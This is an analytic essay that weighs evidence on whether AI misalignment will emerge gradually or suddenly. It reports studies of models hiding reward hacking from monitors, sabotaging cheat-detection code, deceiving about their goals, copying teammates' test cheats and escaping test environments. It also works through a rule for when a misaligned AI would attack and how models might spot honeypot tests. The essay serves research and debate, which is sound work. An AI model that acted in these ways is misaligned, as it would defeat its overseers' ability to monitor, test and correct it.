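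If signs of cheating in the solutions track the number of cheats, there were 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A developer who only counted cheating-related words in the reasoning would have seen what looked like a large improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, admissions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change in admissions.

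Yudkowsky predicted this effect in his 2022 list of lethal problems, where he wrote that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly selects for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He deserves credit for the prediction, but OpenAI researchers had demonstrated the effect by 2025, so Google's result surprised neither camp. The result mainly reduces how much anyone can learn from other good scores. The continuity camp can add that Google found the problem in a small, harmless run, and that Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

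Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to, according to Dragan and Popa, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a small amount of bad training could change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of that training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user, then asked it questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions included harmful advice or claims such as that AI should enslave humans, while none of the original GPT-4o's answers did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

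In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code to use in a security class. The code was just as flawed, but the broad misconduct didn't appear. This seems to be because the examples now implied that the assistant writing them was helping users rather than harming them.

Emergent misalignment doesn't seem to require a threshold level of ability. Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it in three families of models, including one model with only half a billion parameters, by training them on data such as bad medical advice. Researchers at OpenAI traced much of the effect to a pattern of internal activity they associated with a misaligned persona. They also found that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore a model's alignment.

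Few people in either camp seem to have predicted this. Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that he wouldn't have predicted it, and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He reasoned that if learning to write insecure code also makes a model worse in unrelated ways, the model must have linked many good things together, so training it towards some of them might also train it towards the others. That would support the continuity camp. But the argument over Barnett's essay was about whether good goals are easier for a model to reach than bad ones, and in this case 6,000 examples were enough to push a well-behaved model towards the bad ones.

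Betley's team chose harmful training data, but in November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that ordinary training could produce something similar. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could cheat on. As the model learned to cheat, its misconduct rose on every other measure they used. When simply asked about its goals, it reasoned deceptively in about half of its responses. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

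Standard safety training made the model behave well in chat conversations but left much of the misconduct in place when it worked as an agent. Of the study's results, this one best fits the discontinuity camp's view, because the training fixed what the testers could easily see but missed the setting where a fault could do more damage. Another result fits the continuity camp's view better. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a technique developers call inoculation prompting, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Together, the two results hardly favour either side.

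### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, changed only what models could see, rather than retraining them as those experiments did. Across 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents received programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it wrote code to get past the test, which its instructions forbade.

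Only 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their earlier work. After seeing a teammate's cheat that the record listed as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A further experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three models:

| Model | No cheats in the record | One | Three |
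|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |

These figures show no steady change across generations. GPT-4.1 is the oldest of the three models, yet it falls between the two versions of GPT-5.6 when a cheat is visible. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that another team found Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The later Claude model may be better behaved, or the ranking may depend on the test.

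Catching cheats only partly deterred later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing cheats in the record that were nearly all marked as rejected. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as permission, and that they can also learn a working method from any cheat they see.

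The cheating habit mostly stayed within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only an earlier agent's written notes, 39% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Honest warnings greatly reduced cheating in small teams. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 of 80 after one warning, and 2 of 80 after two.

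Developers have mostly tested models one at a time. A model that cheated 7% of the time in such a test later cheated in nearly every case, with no change in its ability. The discontinuity camp probably thought this kind of fragility more likely than the continuity camp did, since it puts less trust in good behaviour under familiar conditions. But Soares's claim is about what happens when ability rises, and Vaid held ability fixed. The continuity camp can also point out that an ordinary experiment on programming exercises exposed the problem and revealed an easy remedy that often worked.

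### Do more capable models make more consistent mistakes?

The discontinuity camp most fears an AI that consistently pursues a wrong goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested how consistent models' mistakes are. They usually asked a model each question at least 30 times and divided its error into bias, the tendency to go wrong in the same way every time, and variance, the inconsistent part.

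error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Error-incoherence ranges from 0, for a model that always gives the same wrong answer, to 1, for a model whose mistakes are all inconsistent.

Hägele and colleagues found that models' mistakes became less consistent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. This held for Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Chinese Qwen3 models, on tasks that included science questions and programming. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made fewer mistakes overall, and their mistakes on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, mistakes became less consistent with size, although that trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that future AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

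This counts somewhat against Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a capable system to become a coherent planner. It counts for less than it first appears to, because error-incoherence is a share of the error, and the share can rise while behaviour becomes more consistent in absolute terms. Here is an example with invented figures:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
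| Small model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Large model | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 70% |
| Large model, average of seven attempts | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 25% |

The large model is less random than the small one, but randomness makes up a larger share of its error. The last row shows the effect of averaging seven independent attempts, which divides the variance by seven and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele's team also found that combining attempts made errors more consistent. An AI that can check its work by repeating it could therefore remove much of its randomness but keep any consistent fault.

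The study also measured bias by comparing the models' answers with the correct ones, and a model can be consistently wrong about chemistry without having a goal. Soares would add that none of these 2025 models had reached the turn. This evidence seems to favour the continuity camp by a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.3 to 1.

### Why assessors thought the risk was low

Anthropic has rated the risk from its own models' misalignment several times. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Karnofsky co-wrote, put the risk from that summer's models at very low, though not fully negligible. The rating was still "very low" in February 2026, but by August Anthropic had raised it to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). This increase followed a period in which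 audit scores had improved. The rating and the scores can both be right, because risk depends on what a model can do as well as how it tends to behave.

The August rating relies partly on the continuity camp's reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, widespread and undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and one of its four supporting claims is based on experience with earlier Anthropic models. The discontinuity camp rejects this inference from earlier models to newer ones. Anthropic also acknowledges in the report's limitations that the inference could fail, because capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

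In October, METR published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Barnes had taken part in the 2021 conversations. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

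If METR is right that models have so far been too weak to do great harm, the absence of a catastrophe is very weak evidence for either camp, because such models would not have caused one whether or not they were aligned.

Limited ability may not provide this protection for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November, drew on much more non-public information. METR again agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, this time from automating AI research, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), however, finds no significant acceleration of Google's AI research as a whole, with people still involved in the parts that AI is starting to automate.

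### Two readings from inside Anthropic

Leike thinks the results of 2025 make alignment look increasingly solvable. He was impressed by how well simple interventions worked, though he notes they would also make it easy to train a malicious Claude. He calls the present stage "easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, developers will be trying to raise a score on a test they can't inspect and don't fully trust. He considers this problem unsolved. His team spent much of 2025 working on how to supervise difficult tasks with no clear right answer and made little progress.

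Leike is optimistic because he expects people to need less than a full solution. They have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and that model would then work out how to align superintelligence. He thinks people could check its work, since alignment research is their own field, and he expects the change to be gradual. Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code and reads most of the transcripts.

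A commenter on the post objected that science corrects itself because independent researchers make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. People couldn't check all the small judgements that research involves, such as what to plot and which result looks worth following up. The objection is a good one, and the audit scores that encouraged Leike don't resolve it, because they measure misconduct rather than shared error.

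Evan Hubinger, also an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agrees with Leike that current models are mostly well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he reviews the original reasons for expecting alignment to be difficult and asks whether researchers have encountered those difficulties yet. Supervising a system smarter than its supervisors was expected to be hard because people couldn't judge its work, but they can still judge the work of today's models. Models have sometimes behaved well for the wrong reasons, but so far people have been able to detect this, often because the models' written reasoning revealed bad intentions.

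At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger had put probabilities on three ways in which training could lead to catastrophe:

- Training a model to predict text might produce misalignment by itself (5–10%).
- Reinforcement learning might accidentally bring out a misaligned persona that the model had learned from its text (10–15%).
- Heavy reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world might create agents that seek power (20–25%).

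He has since lowered the first to 1–5%, because models that only predict text have stayed predictors as they grew. Moving from the middle of the old range (7.5%) to the middle of the new one (3%) takes a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, or 1.4 bits. He made a real concession to the evidence from successive models, but only about the danger he had always thought least likely.

He gave no new figures for the other two. Misaligned personas have appeared, but he thinks the crude ones, such as the blackmailer, come from fiction about AI. A weak model can't convincingly imitate a superintelligence, so training doesn't reward it for trying. As models improve, he expects training to favour personas based on the model's prediction of how a real superintelligence would act, and a misaligned persona of this kind would hide its misalignment much better. This is close to Soares's view but doesn't require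 a jump in ability.

### After the incidents of 2026

Leike was writing before the summer of 2026, when large groups of AI agents got out of their test environments, cooperated to cheat on tasks and gain resources, and broke into other companies' systems. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe that year as a series of steps towards the outcome the original book predicted. OpenAI's agents were involved, though a few months earlier Leike had judged OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to be about as well aligned as Anthropic's best model. The incidents fit Shah's warning that behaviour can change a lot between versions, and Vaid's finding that agents in groups can behave much worse than agents alone. They don't prove the audit of GPT-5.2 wrong, because it didn't test those agents in those conditions.

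The discontinuity camp can fairly say that it expected AI to go after resources and that many people dismissed the idea. But it also expected an AI to wait until it was sure to win, and such an AI would be less likely to make clumsy, visible attempts. The continuity camp expected weaker systems to misbehave in ways that people could catch and learn from. By Cotra's account, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning afterwards to improve safety, which is roughly how Christiano expected developers to respond. The incidents therefore slightly favour the continuity camp's view of how misalignment first appears, though their scale is no reassurance that developers were controlling it well.

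Hubinger considers the remaining danger, power-seeking learned from training on long tasks, the most serious. When he wrote, developers had done little of this training, so the good results up to then were not evidence against the danger. He thought developers were moving toward such training, and gave the example of Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a small business over a long period. A model trained to succeed at this would earn its rewards by gathering resources and staying in operation. Hubinger thinks researchers can probably study the danger before it arises in practice by deliberately training models to seek power and then trying to remove the tendency.

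## Which of these conditions can be tested before AI is superhuman?

Few of the conditions in this debate have a shortcut like Hubinger's, and some can't be checked until the answer no longer matters.

| When people can check | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Already resolved | Olympiad gold by 2025; the size of the Atari gain; an AGI project costing over $50 billion; a training run costing $1 billion |
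| Measurable now | Trillions a year in AI investment and revenue; Nvidia's markup; breaks in benchmark trends; how much AI speeds up AI research; a good alignment paper written mainly by AI; an advance that ruins one of Pope's alignment techniques |
| Measurable only in the last months before superhuman AI | AI doing all AI research; the time from the first automated researchers to an intelligence explosion; a completed four-year doubling of world output; whether alignment survives open-ended learning |
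| Not measurable before superhuman AI | Whether an AI that could take over chooses not to; whether superintelligence arrives without a sharp left turn; whether a learned idea of human values stays safe when a far stronger system maximises it |

Some conditions have already resolved with little notice. In September 2021 Christiano said he would have been wrong if all hell broke loose in 2025, by which he meant something like a Dyson sphere (a shell of solar collectors around a star), not just a feeling that things were crazy. That didn't happen, but Yudkowsky hadn't forecast it for 2025 either, so the result hardly favours either side. Christiano also asked whether Yudkowsky would be surprised if AI was a big deal ten years later but there was still no AGI. Yudkowsky said "mildly", so that outcome in September 2031 would change his view only slightly.

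The conditions that can be tested early are mostly about money and speed, while most of those that can only be tested late are about whether AI stays aligned. Evidence from the last months might still be useful. Yudkowsky saw "some tiny utility" in Christiano declaring, six months before the end, that Yudkowsky had been right. Christiano replied that he cared a lot about those six months and expected most things to be clearer by then, regardless of their bets. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about whether other people would notice.

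### Why quiet years count for so little

Yudkowsky and Christiano both described why their disagreement is hard to test early. Yudkowsky wrote that in his own scenario, business continues as usual until the world abruptly starts to end, while in Christiano's, growth is smooth and ends the world smoothly. Before the world starts to end, both men would mostly extrapolate the same trends. Christiano could win a bet on growth while everyone was still alive, but Yudkowsky couldn't win one until doom, so Christiano said they would need a way to give Yudkowsky credit earlier.

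Suppose, with invented numbers, that the discontinuity camp gives each year a 5% chance of containing the fatal break and the continuity camp gives it 2%. The likelihood ratio for a year without a break is then:

98% ÷ 95% ≈ 1.03

Five such years favour the continuity camp by about 1.17 to 1, and it takes about 22 years to reach 2 to 1. The break itself would be much stronger evidence, but nobody would survive to learn from it. Smaller jumps that people survive can shift the odds faster, which is why Christiano wanted both men to give probabilities for a batch of them.

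The dialogue *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* makes a similar point with an investment fraud. A spokesman argues that everyone who invested with a man named Bernie Bankman got back 144% of their money after two years, so new investors will too. A Ponzi scheme pays early investors with later investors' money, so it can match an honest fund's record as long as new money keeps coming in. An investor would learn more from an hour with the accounts than from another year of payments. But the comparison gives no reason to think that AI resembles a fraud, so someone who predicts a break still has to supply that reason separately.

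Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether past AI advances already count against Christiano's view. Yudkowsky claimed that people who thought like Christiano kept getting "caught flat-footed" by events such as AlphaGo and GPT-3. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky could say this only if he had made different predictions in advance.

Yudkowsky answered that the same rule applied to Christiano, who couldn't get credit for being unsurprised by GPT-3 unless he had said beforehand that he expected it. He thought Dario Amodei deserved some credit because he had clearly predicted it. He also suggested that Christiano publish his own view of the next five years, without an opponent. Christiano didn't see how that would help, because if two of his 20 unlikely events happened, he still wouldn't know whether to pay more attention to Yudkowsky.

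A view that makes no predictions about events before the end may still be true, but then past surprises can't support it. Yudkowsky can avoid this problem by giving probabilities for earlier events, and Christiano worked out a hypothetical example. In it, Christiano gives each of eight surprising events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gives each 12%. If none happens, the odds shift by a factor of two towards Christiano. If one happens, they shift by a factor of about 1.5 towards Yudkowsky. The two agreed on only one such bet, about the Olympiad.

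### Can weaker systems serve as trials?

In the case of value learning, the discontinuity camp's main argument is that an AI able to escape correction has a choice that no weaker AI had. Suppose a misaligned AI tries to take over only when it expects to gain by trying, where *p* is its chance of success:

*p* × value of success > (1 − *p*) × cost of failure

If failure would be 99 times as bad for an AI as success would be good, it needs a chance of success above 99% to justify attacking. An AI might well be this cautious if it expected better chances later. A model with a 90% chance would wait, as would its successor with a 98% chance, but the next model, with a 99.5% chance, would attack. The chance of success rose smoothly across the three models and their goals never changed, but tests of the first two would have found only good behaviour.

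However, a less patient AI following the same rule will act early. If failure is only as bad for it as success is good, it will try whenever its chance of success is above 50%, and an AI that overrates its chances will try even sooner. Weaker systems should therefore give a warning unless nearly all misaligned AIs are patient and good at judging their chances, which the agents that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 were not.

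Yudkowsky also expected some warnings, but thought people would misread them or be unable to act on them. He wrote that before any AI can hide its plans completely, a less capable one will partly understand its situation and avoid doing things its operators would notice and dislike. He expected the operators to be pleased with its good behavior. If they were alarmed instead, he thought they would try to align it and fail, and somebody else would go ahead anyway.

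The continuity camp replies that each new model partly tests the methods that aligned the last one. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that if every model is only 10% more capable than its predecessor, methods that work on one will probably work on the next, and developers can add whatever they find missing. This is reasonable for a single step, but at 10% a step, AI becomes ten times as capable in about 24 steps. If the methods have a 99% chance of still working after each step, they have only a 79% chance of working through all 24. The argument therefore depends heavily on developers adding what is missing, which they can do only if they notice the failure.

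Developers can also give a model a fake opportunity to escape or seize control. How much they learn depends on whether the model believes the opportunity is real. Suppose a misaligned model always takes the opportunity unless it recognises the test, while an aligned model never takes it. If the misaligned model recognises 20% of tests, good behaviour on a single test is five times as likely from an aligned model as from a misaligned one. If it recognises 80%, good behaviour is only 1.25 times as likely. Developers can therefore test weaker systems on the choice that worries Yudkowsky, but each test provides less evidence as models get better at recognising tests.

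### Forecasting the next model's behaviour

Some optimists think that a model's values come mostly from its training data rather than its architecture. If so, someone who knows the data and has studied earlier models should be able to predict how the next one will behave. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests this with more than 5,000 questions about whether a given set of training data will cause a given fault in a given model, covering 17 models, 32 sets of data and 16 kinds of fault. The five most capable models were held back, so forecasters had to use weaker models to predict stronger ones. One method combined several signals, including how often weaker models had developed the fault and how often the stronger model showed it before the extra training. It did significantly better than chance. This is a modest result, but the method could have failed to beat chance if stronger models learned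 entirely different lessons from the same data.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a harder test on a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Before its release, the researchers ran the model in a simulated deployment and forecast how often it would misbehave in ChatGPT, based on how simulated and actual rates had compared for earlier GPT-5 models. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. A forecast of 1 in 10,000 might therefore mean anything from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50,000, which is useful for planning but not very precise.

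The researchers also registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear at a rate of about 0.003% or more. In a billion conversations, that would leave room for nearly 30,000 cases. And when a fault never appeared in the simulation, they used a standard correction to avoid a forecast of exactly zero:

estimated rate = (cases + ½) ÷ (conversations + 1)

With no cases in 100,000 conversations, the estimated rate is about 1 in 200,000. That figure comes entirely from the sample size. It doesn't show what the model would do with an opportunity that never came up in those conversations.

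A series of registered forecasts could still give the discontinuity camp a way to gain evidence before AI is superhuman, which it mostly lacks. Suppose the continuity camp gives a 90% chance that the next model's rates will fall within a factor of five of the forecast, and the discontinuity camp gives 80%. A correct forecast then favours the continuity camp by 1.125 to 1, or 0.17 bits. A wrong one favours the discontinuity camp by 2 to 1, or 1 bit, so it counts as much as nearly six correct ones. In practice a miss would count for less, since Shah already expects behaviour to vary between versions. It would count for more if the forecasts had been accurate for years and then failed just as models gained an important new ability. Soares could accept any number of correct forecasts without changing his mind, because he expects them to fail only at the turn.

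### Weak teachers and strong students

If AI becomes superhuman, people will have to supervise systems that know more than they do. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to study this in advance, known as weak-to-strong supervision. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains, they trained a strong model only on the answers of a weaker one and checked whether the student surpassed its teacher. A model at the level of GPT-4, with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, made up a substantial part of the difference between them. Researchers usually report this as the share of the performance gap recovered:

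gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 81%, and the student could have scored 90% by learning from correct answers, then the student has recovered 21 of the 30 points, or 70% of the gap.

The student can do better than its teacher because it already knows a lot from pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved for a simplified model that pretraining can give the student a good enough starting point to surpass its teacher, whereas earlier work had shown that a random start fails. The student improves until it reaches a limit set by the teacher's consistent errors. Suppose a teacher gets 20% of answers wrong, half at random and half because of a fixed misconception. The student may learn to ignore the random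 errors, but it will tend to learn the misconception. This matters for value learning because a language model has read a great deal about human values, so imperfect human feedback might be enough to bring out what it knows. But if people consistently approve of answers that merely look good, a stronger student may learn to produce those.

By 2026 the method worked very well on some tasks. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a filter that uses the teacher's internal activity to predict which of its answers are right. The student trains only on the answers that pass the filter. On general knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, this matched and sometimes beat training on correct answers. Each student could also teach a stronger one, and a chain of such steps did better than having the weakest model teach the strongest directly. That is roughly how the continuity camp hopes alignment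 will proceed. However, the filter presumably has to learn from questions with known answers, and nobody has those for what a superintelligence should do.

Anthropic has also had AI do the research itself. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of its researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small Qwen models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain vanished when Anthropic tried the method on a production model. Anthropic also found that the AI researchers gamed their scores in ways it hadn't anticipated, and concluded that the main difficulty was now designing good measures. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes a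 later project in which Claude trained models to do better on public tests for faults such as deception and sycophancy. The more developers do this, the less they can infer about the next model from a good score on those tests.

If a method for training strong models with weaker teachers kept working on production models, over large gaps in ability, that should encourage Leike, who considers supervision of work that people can't judge an unsolved problem. It would hardly change Soares's mind, because the result is perhaps only 1.2 times as probable on the continuity camp's view as on his, which is about a quarter of a bit of evidence. Soares doubts that the intended goal would survive, not that the student could learn the right answers, and the student in these experiments has no goal of its own that the teacher's answers threaten. Researchers could make the test more relevant to him by secretly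 giving the strong model an unwanted goal and a reason to hide it, then checking whether the weak teacher's training removes it. If it did, that might provide a full bit of evidence, though the student would still be too weak to take over.

### Changing how a model learns

Pope proposed testing whether ordinary advances in AI ruin existing alignment techniques. A more demanding version would test the open-ended learning that worries Byrnes, in which a system permanently drops ideas that make no sense and builds on the rest.

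Researchers could take a small, well-behaved model and measure how it behaves, including when it has a chance to cheat. They could then let one copy work on hard problems for a long time, judge its own ideas, and permanently change itself to retain the ideas it accepts. Another copy would get a similar amount of ordinary training, since any further training can alter a model's behaviour. Both copies would then take tests that neither had seen. The experiment would count only if the self-taught copy could solve problems that the original couldn't, without having received new data. Otherwise Byrnes could fairly say that no open-ended learning had taken place.

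The two camps have a real disagreement here. Suppose the continuity camp gives an 80% chance that the model's values will persist and the discontinuity camp gives 40%:

- If they persist: 80% ÷ 40% = 2, or 1 bit for the continuity camp
- If they change for the worse: 60% ÷ 20% = 3, or 1.6 bits for the discontinuity camp

These numbers are invented, but we would learn more from either result than from many correct forecasts of ordinary models. The result should change Byrnes's and Pope's views most, because they disagree about what happens when a system keeps changing its own ideas. Soares might say that a small model was still far from the turn, so he should announce beforehand how much learning would be enough. The experiment wouldn't show how a system behaves once it could really escape. It would also require building a simple version of what the discontinuity camp fears, which is a good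 reason to start with a very small one.

### Testing the intuition in other sciences

In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit calls intuitions about whether the world is continuous one of the few main factors behind all disagreements about AI safety. If he is right, people could test those intuitions on subjects where a discontinuity wouldn't kill anyone. Wentworth, whose views were close to Yudkowsky's, suggested such tests after reading the 2021 conversations.

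Wentworth's first example was the Phillips curve, a relationship between inflation and unemployment that economists had found by fitting a line to past data. In the late 1960s Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps each worked out a theory of why the relationship existed, and Friedman correctly forecast that it would fail in the next recession. Wentworth thought that trends in AI might fail in the same way when their underlying causes changed. A defender of the continuous view replied that his version covered only trends in measures that many people were working hard to improve, and he doubted that the Phillips curve was one.

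Wentworth then predicted a sudden jump in how long scientists can keep mice alive. He believed the major diseases of ageing share a cause, and that fixing it would cure them all at once, much as finding the core of intelligence would bring a sudden jump in AI. The defender expected a series of partial treatments instead, but he also thought very little effort was going into the problem, so a jump wouldn't surprise him much. He considered staking $100 against Wentworth's $300 that no jump would come. Wentworth saw no point in the bet, because those odds imply a 75% chance of a jump, which was about what he believed. Despite their opposite intuitions, the two had nearly the same forecast, so neither outcome would have changed their minds much.

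Wentworth's other examples had similar problems. He cited Sputnik as a leap in how far a country could deliver a bomb, but a commenter answered that the rocket's range was only about twice that of a Second World War bomber. He also expected GPT-4 to improve more than its size alone would predict. Someone pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said GPT-4 would use much more computing power, so someone who believed in steady trends could also expect a big improvement.

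A fair version of this test would need a list of measures that neither side had picked for its own purposes, all in fields with heavy investment, and a definition of a jump for each. Suppose there were 20 measures, and the discontinuity camp gave each a 15% chance of jumping within ten years while the continuity camp gave each 5%. Three jumps would favour the discontinuity camp by about 4 to 1, and a single jump would favour the continuity camp by nearly 3 to 1. The result should change what Wentworth and his critic expect of technology in general. It should change their views on AI takeoff much less, since intelligence may not improve in the way batteries or mouse lifespans do. It would not change their views on alignment, because batteries have no goals that might fail to carry over as they improve.

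## Did either side change its mind?

People in this debate have changed their views in several ways, and only some of the changes bear on whether AI will break from its trend. They can concede a point and keep the larger view, as Yudkowsky did over EfficientZero. They can revise a probability, as Hubinger did when he lowered his estimate of the danger from models that only predict text. They can drop a premise and keep the conclusion, for instance by still expecting catastrophe without relying on a sudden leap in ability. Or they can change only their timelines and expect the same events sooner. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that many people revised their timelines in November 2026 after METR reported faster progress at Anthropic.

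### Christiano after the Olympiad bet

Christiano had said that he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% if AI won Olympiad gold, or to somewhat less if it couldn't solve the hardest problems. After the 2025 contest he confirmed that AI had won gold, conceding the bet. That confirmation doesn't show whether he changed his probability, and his most widely reported statements since then are about how soon superhuman AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be.

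Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, in a series organised by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he began on 9 November by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. If AI development continued as fast as possible, he thought a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real figure was lower, because governments might intervene. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, wrote that the speakers' overall message was about a "rapidly collapsing safety timeline".

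A week later, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of a takeover in the coming year looked more like 10% than 1% (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers didn't slow down. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

Christiano has shortened his timelines much more than the bet required. In 2022 he gave a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040 and said gold might raise it to 40%. Spread evenly over 18 years, 40% is less than 3% a year. He now gives about a 33% chance that an even more powerful kind of AI will arrive within the next year if nobody slows down.

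None of these figures is a probability of hard takeoff, since a takeover within three years could follow either a sudden leap or very fast but steady progress. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Christiano telling Patel there was very little chance of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth". He seems to have meant that the transition would be disorderly, rather than conceding to Yudkowsky that AI's abilities would jump, because he had just said that lots of things would go wrong and that people would probably need to slow the process. Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016.

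The one-in-three figure is nevertheless awkward for his older predictions. In 2018 he expected extremely powerful AI to arrive in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening", including very fast economic growth. When he offered Yudkowsky a bet on growth in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he said Yudkowsky would win if it became clear that AI doing AI research would reach a singularity, or runaway progress, before the economy had time to grow rapidly. World output still grows by about 3% a year, so superintelligence within a year would probably meet that condition. Suppose the chance that it would is 90%:

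one-third × 90% = 30%

That equals the total probability he gave in 2022 for a hard takeoff, even without counting any year after the next one. His recent statements therefore seem to commit him to a probability above 30%, at least if nobody slows down.

He could still avoid this conclusion by returning to his 2018 definition, which depends only on economic growth. Even with superintelligence, expanding factories and power stations might take years. If world output grew by 10%, then 30%, then 60%, it would more than double in three years without doubling in any one of them, and takeoff would count as slow. But AI would have become superhuman while the economy still looked ordinary, which is much closer to the order of events Yudkowsky predicted.

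According to Patel, Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. Christiano hopes that AI systems will solve alignment during the intelligence explosion. This hope depends on a period, long expected by the continuity camp, when AI is already very useful for alignment research and people can still trust it.

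Christiano also wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). This brings him closer to Yudkowsky and Soares on policy, but it doesn't show that he now shares their theory, because people who expect a slow takeoff have their own reason to care about policy. Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten that the slower the takeoff someone expects, the more they should work on steering governments and companies, and the less on settling every technical detail beforehand.

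### Yudkowsky on Hanson, language models and takeoff

When Yudkowsky most clearly admitted an error about the pace of AI, he moved further from the continuity camp. In 2021 he said that he had been too moderate, because progress between 2015 and 2020 had departed from Hanson's view even more than he had expected. He also claimed that later events had supported him more than Hanson in their 2008 debate.

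Readers who scored the old debate disagreed about who did better. One thought that AI had followed something much closer to Hanson's gradual path, despite some sudden changes in particular systems. Another would have taken many more points off Hanson than off Yudkowsky, while giving both a lot of credit for recognising early that AI would matter. Both readers could be partly right, since AI can advance gradually but still faster than either man expected.

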